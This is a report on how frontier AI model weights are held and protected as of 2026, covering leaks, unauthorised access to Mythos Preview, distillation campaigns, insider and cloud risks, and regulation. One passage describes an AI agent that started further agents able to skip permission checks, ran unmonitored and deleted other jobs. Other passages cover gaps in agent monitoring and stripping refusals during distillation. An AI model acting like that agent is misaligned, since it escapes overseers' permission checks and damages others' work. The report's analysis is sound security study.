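Anlatan, the company behind the service, tried to remove the files. In a notice to GitHub that November, it complained that a user's project linked to downloads of its stolen software and included code from its private systems (Anlatan, 2022). The company had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The notice listed 23 further copies of the project.

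NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model in August 2024, nearly two years after the leak, according to the files in *nai-anime-v1-full*. It allowed people to use them for research and personal purposes. By then the model was several generations old and had little commercial value.

NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Stable Diffusion itself reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, shortly before its planned release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. The leak therefore shortened the period in which the weights were secret only slightly.

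| Model | Who had the weights | Time to leak | What the developer did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model (2022) | The developer | Days after the service launched | Sent takedown notices, and published an early model in 2024 |
| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers, number unknown | Seven days after the announcement | Disabled a link, sent takedown notices, and opened the next version to the public |
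| Miqu (2024) | Mistral and a few customers | About four months at most after pretraining | Asked for credit and left the files online |

### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed by December 2026. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and the best-known leaks at Anthropic in 2026 did not include weights.

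One of those leaks exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Futurism, Anthropic said the leak included no customer data or weights, but it revealed techniques for making a model work as an agent. The Decoder reported that people had copied the code more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns. It also reported that human error had exposed information about Anthropic's Mythos model a few days earlier.

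Some thefts may have stayed secret, but the lack of known cases suggests that nobody has stolen a leading model and then published it. Other developers and users would probably have recognised the model, as they recognised Miqu.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that these defenders were more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access the same day.

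One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group benefited from the contractor's access. According to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg, the group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken those details from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training.

A source told Bloomberg that the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The unauthorised use had lasted about two weeks when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), later reported that Anthropic had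 revoked the access.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But two weeks with a model this good at hacking could have been enough to do serious harm if the group had wanted to.

The incident also shows why a list of approved customers can understate how many people can reach a model. Each customer or contractor has its own employees, passwords and suppliers, which Anthropic cannot supervise as closely as its own staff. Restricting Mythos to about 40 companies greatly reduced the number of users, but people Anthropic had not chosen still gained access.

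### The Google engineer

In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Hacker News reports that he had taken more than 2,000 confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, while involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to 10.

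The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They could help a company build the computing system needed to train large models. The charges did not concern the theft of a finished model's weights.

Ding already had permission to read the documents. He copied text from them into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Google discovered the scheme in late 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began, when it learned that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in China.

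Model weights would have been harder to take this way because they are much larger. Even if the documents averaged one megabyte each, all 2,000 would total two gigabytes, 1/500 the size of a one-terabyte model. Google took more than a year to notice the theft, and other companies may be no better at detecting the theft of design knowledge.

Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not have contained trade secrets because thousands of employees could read them, and said that Google "chose openness over security". US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The jury rejected the defence, but wide access is still a security risk. A company can have a strong legal claim to information that many of its employees are able to steal. Google's openness presumably also helped its engineers work, and compartmentalisation would take away that advantage.

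### Distillation on an industrial scale

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of secretly training their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). It gave the total number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of the accusations.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
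| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to US models, apparently to collect conversations for training.

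Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies allegedly got around this with networks of accounts opened under false identities or paid for with stolen cards. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used 5,380 such accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Anthropic says the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training.

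These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic describes its attributions as high-confidence, but they depend on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. The totals also include exchanges that were not direct training examples. For instance, most of the Zhipu traffic during one ten-day period was for cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected.

In the same month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) warned about Chinese distillation campaigns. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The warning supports the claim that such campaigns are widespread, but it may not be fully independent of Anthropic's evidence, because AI companies share information about attacks with the government.

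Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder by showing summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, asking suspicious users to prove their identity and banning accounts. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Like revoking disc keys, banning accounts stops further copying through those accounts, but the other company keeps what it has already collected.

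Restricting access worked better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the public. It also says that Zhipu gave up copying the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model.

### What distillation copies

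In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student. The student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. For an answer of n tokens, it tries to reduce the average error

−(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

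Here q₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, q₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If the teacher wrote "The cat sat on the mat" and the student gave "mat" a probability of 20 per cent, that token adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 60 per cent, the token adds 0.51. Training on millions of answers in this way makes the student behave more like the teacher.

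The student model has its own weights and can differ from the original model in size and architecture. Distillation is therefore different from the experiments that recovered part of a model's actual weights.

The student model must also get most of its general knowledge from elsewhere. If the exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain about 151 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the 1.4 trillion that Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model in 2023. A company that distils Claude must still pay for the chips, data and engineers to train a capable model of its own, an expense that someone who steals weights can avoid.

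Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject. This is probably because the student learns general ways of reasoning that it can apply to other problems. But it may not acquire an ability that the teacher rarely showed in its answers.

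The teacher model's filters and account checks stay on its developer's servers, as they do when weights are stolen. The student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests from the teacher's outputs only if the training examples included enough refusals, and the student's developer can leave those out.

Distillation may help explain how Zhipu's GLM-5.3 acquired strong hacking abilities so soon after Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled another US company's best model on hacking problems shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. How much this contributed is unknown, because Zhipu also had its own researchers and training methods.

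### How the losses came to light

In several of these cases, the people responsible revealed the loss through their actions. Someone posted LLaMA and Miqu on public websites, word of the Mythos group's activities reached a journalist, and Ding publicly promoted his start-up. A spy agency would have no reason to do any of this. Distillation is easier for a developer to detect, because the requests pass through its servers.

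The public cases are therefore most useful for judging leaks by people who want to share a model. For those leaks, the evidence supports limiting how many parties hold the weights. LLaMA leaked a week after it was released to approved researchers, and Miqu leaked soon after it was shared, even though only a few customers had it.

But both models came from companies that already published some of their work, so the leakers may have thought a leak would do little harm. A cloud company that stores a leading closed model has a valuable contract to lose and much stronger reasons to protect it. Nobody knows how many other developers have shared private weights without a leak, so two well-known leaks are not enough to reliably estimate how often such sharing leads to one.

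NovelAI's case shows that limiting the number of holders is not enough to protect a model's weights. NovelAI had not shared its weights with anyone, but an intruder stole the company's own copy.

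## Who holds frontier weights in 2026 and how well they are protected

A leading closed model usually runs on computers that belong to several organisations, even though one company trained it. Developers rent much of their computing power, sell access through other companies' cloud services and install some models on government networks. Each arrangement can add another organisation that holds the weights.

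### Holders and users

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available through Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each cloud company had its own copy, four organisations held the weights. Assuming, for illustration, a 1 per cent risk of a leak per holder per year, the chance of at least one leak within two years would be about 8 per cent.

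The true number of holders may be smaller if one of the cloud companies sells access to a copy running on someone else's machines, or larger if a company runs several sites under separate management.

OpenAI also depends on partners. By the end of 2025 it had contracts to rent computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Google needs fewer partners because it runs its Gemini models mostly in its own data centres.

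Copies of frontier weights are also held on classified networks. In February 2026, Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for US national security work, ran on Amazon's clouds for Secret and Top Secret information. Every user needed a security clearance and had to work from an approved network. Anthropic did not monitor how they used the models. The most capable version was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a thief who took it would not have had the more capable Opus 4.6. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

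Since 2025 Google has offered Gemini on servers that customers keep in their own buildings, including servers with no internet connection. Google relies partly on confidential computing to hide the weights, but researchers have repeatedly defeated this technology on machines they could physically open.

| Party | Example | Has a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's own service | Yes |
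| A cloud company | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude | Yes, if the model runs on its machines |
| A classified network | Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Yes |
| A government laboratory | Los Alamos, under its agreement with OpenAI | Yes, once the model is installed |
| A customer with its own servers | Buyers of Google's on-premises Gemini | Yes, in protected form |
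| A paying customer, contractor or outside tester | The companies that received access to Mythos Preview | No |

Outside testers often use models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, but they normally send their requests to the developer's servers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked testers to block every connection from their test systems except the one to the model's interface.

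The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why it matters whether someone holds a model or only uses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what was probably the same incident, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's interface. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

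A developer can also keep a model for its own use. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an experimental model called Model 2. The model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If Model 2 stays internal, Anthropic doesn't need copies of it to serve customers. But if it runs on rented machines, their owner still has a copy of what may be Anthropic's most valuable model to steal.

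### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic has its own security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. It applies the standard to models that could give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. In its May 2025 safety policy (version 2.2), the company promised to protect the weights of these models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

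In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably breaking this promise. Weights are at most as secure as the data centres that run the model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic, had Claude in their data centres. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude.

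Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protection in every cloud and had made no exceptions. By Habryka's account, Clinton later said that an amendment of 14 May 2025 answered the objection. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 had to withstand, but the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made the change eight days before first applying the standard, to Claude Opus 4.

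The policy defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, took "insiders" to include people at partner companies, and cited a US government definition in support. Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy that way. He estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, when readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

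Karnofsky doubted that so many people were involved, and said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. This narrowed the exception, but it also meant that Anthropic had promised protection against most data centre staff, because a technician who can open a server but has no permission to read the weights would not count as a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he did not know exactly how it had checked its partners. Habryka thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights.

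The public technical evidence does not settle how well frontier weights are protected. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that the servers protect data from an employee who misuses a login, but weaker evidence that they protect it from someone who can attach equipment to a server, as the attacks on memory encryption showed.

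Habryka has the stronger case about the wording, because a promise to resist corporate espionage would normally cover espionage by the three technology companies with the best opportunity to attempt it. But Karnofsky has a strong case that such a theft is unlikely, because it would be a serious crime and could badly damage the cloud company's business. Habryka agreed, and put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

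Even on that estimate, these attempts would add 3 percentage points to the yearly risk if half of them succeeded, a large part of the 5 to 11 per cent that the two-year goal allows. A foreign state recruiting one employee at a cloud company might be a more realistic danger, but Anthropic had excluded that threat from ASL-3.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 risk report uses almost the same definition of a sophisticated insider and still does not specify whether partners' staff are included.

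### The reported SL3 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's five-level scale. The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah, which carried Reuters' account, said Reuters could not independently verify the report. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 to stop most standard state operations.

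Two former US officials said on the record that the companies needed stronger security. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). Rosen said this was well below what they needed against a state as capable as China. She wanted them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

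Neither company is known to have disputed the rating. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights but that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more. It called this a national security matter that required cooperation between industry and government. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Other outlets reported that OpenAI had not immediately commented, so its reply may have come later.

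The rating is plausible, but its basis is hard to judge because the news accounts do not name the assessors or explain how they tested the companies. An assessor who compared each company's measures with RAND's 2024 list could reach a different result from one who tried to break in. A single rating may also hide large differences between sites, since a developer could have SL4 protection in one cluster and much less where a cloud partner runs the same model.

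A low rating also doesn't show that a theft occurred. The Israeli news site ynet pointed out in *חשש בארה"ב* that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

### Attackers that Anthropic does not claim to stop

Anthropic's own publications support the rating. In February it listed three groups that ASL-3 was not meant to stop:

- state programmes that target the company specifically
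- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new methods of attack
- sophisticated insiders

The last exclusion may help explain a rating just below SL3, which covers insiders.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes three reasons the company gave for expecting the problem to get harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Closing easier ways to copy a model, such as distillation, also makes stealing the weights more attractive.

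A company that would have been satisfied with millions of Claude's answers may put more effort into stealing the model's weights if distillation is blocked. Blocking distillation still makes sense, but a developer that does so may also need to protect its weights better.

Zvi objected that Anthropic was still using ASL-3 protection even though it now had Model 2, whose theft would be "extremely bad". Anthropic itself has recommended a higher standard for the industry. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy calls on developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

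The August report also described a failure inside Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that could skip permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring any of them. Staff found out only when one deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was an accident but has no monitoring records to confirm it. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, but a less disruptive mistake, or a deliberate theft, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

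Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still has gaps. For one broad class of internal requests, in which a model uses software tools, it reviewed a random 0.2 per cent. If an agent did something suspicious in 100 such requests, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18 per cent

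### What developers have done

Anthropic's February report listed ten controls for protecting weights. To make break-ins harder, Anthropic requires employees to log in with physical security keys, which fake login pages cannot copy, and allows only approved software on their devices. Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic also restricts where staff can store the weights and how quickly data can leave its systems.

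Anthropic began a broader security effort in early April 2026, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access (permission that stays active all the time) to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Staff moved to this work could return to their old jobs only after meeting set goals, and most teams had met them by early summer.

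Cutting standing access should reduce the risk from both insiders and stolen passwords, since a thief gains little from an account that can't reach the weights. Blocking outgoing traffic is meant to stop an intruder who has already reached the weights from sending them out. Neither measure does much against someone who can physically remove a drive from a partner's data centre.

In November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The number fixed is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remain, since a capable attacker may need only a few. If the company had found 95 per cent of its vulnerabilities, about 950 would remain, and if it had found 99 per cent, about 180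 would.

Complete isolation has proved harder. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into equally strong physical security. Physical security will matter more as Anthropic builds its own data centres, and in October it added goals for securing them.

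Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its public service come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all the text its models produce internally, which revealed one harmless fault. The system is related to the proposal to detect stolen data by recomputing answers, but Anthropic's stated aim is to make sure nobody has tampered with them.

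OpenAI has published less detail. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI let employees discuss sensitive projects only with colleagues cleared for the same project, kept some of its technology on computers without a network connection, and required approval for connections to the internet. OpenAI's safety policy recognises that models in internal use may need extra security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting such models, describes this recognition as unusual among developers and argues that internal models should have protection that can stop at least OC4 attackers, RAND's class for standard state operations.

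### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that every policy it studied committed the developer to securing its weights as models became more dangerous. The policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ in how specific these commitments are.

| Developer | Statement in its 2025 policy |
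|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommends RAND levels for different abilities, from SL2 for some weapons-related ones to SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research |
| Meta | Limits access to high-risk models to a core research team, with protection against hacking and exfiltration |
| xAI | Aims to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind's statement is the easiest to compare with the SL3 ratings because it uses the same scale. But it only recommends a level for models with a given ability, and does not show which level the company has reached. xAI's goal, like Anthropic's, excludes state attackers. Meta's policy does not specify which class of attacker its protection should stop.

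None of the three policies includes an independent rating, and the news accounts of the Financial Times report give ratings only for OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of ratings for the other companies is not evidence that they are safer. Google may have an advantage because it has long run its own data centres and rebuilt its sign-in system after the 2009 attack, but this is an inference from its history.

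### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. Under the code, a developer has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then put suitable measures in place.

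The code's security objectives for unreleased weights include tracking every copy on every device and at every location. This would give the developer, but not the public, a complete list of everyone holding the weights. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, which fits the finding that weights lose much of their value once an equally capable open model appears.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that signs has to write a framework describing its precautions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might contain, including security measures, an account of how well they work and a role for outside assessors.

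In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send many countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule also set security conditions for some foreign data centres, but it would mainly have limited where companies could send weights, and it would not have set a general standard for protecting them inside the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

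California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal legislation defines a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not it causes harm. A law requiring developers to report every such incident would cover thefts that California's law misses, although developers would still have to discover them first.

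### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can identify AI developers' main cloud partners, which advertise the models they sell, but can check very little of the security. The number of sites with a copy of the weights, the number of people who can access them and the limits on outgoing data are mostly private. Without knowing Anthropic's limit on outgoing data, for example, outsiders can't calculate whether it would delay a thief by days or by years.

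Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of its August report, so readers know which controls exist but not where most of them fall short. The company has warned in its roadmap that it cannot promise "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

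Anthropic's admissions about its security are more credible than its assurances, because it has little reason to invent weaknesses. Its exclusion of state attackers from the threats it claims to stop is therefore fairly strong evidence that it cannot stop them. Its statement that no other frontier developer can stop them either is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems and benefits from the comparison. The Financial Times report partly supports that statement, but only for OpenAI.

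Independent testing can find problems that a company has missed. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise did not test whether someone could steal the weights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Zvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

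Embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, could check more. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. They could confirm how many accounts have access to the weights and whether the cloud partners follow the agreed rules, then publish a rating without revealing the details. They would also add to the number of people with access to sensitive systems, so a developer should let them inspect the controls without giving them a way to copy the weights.
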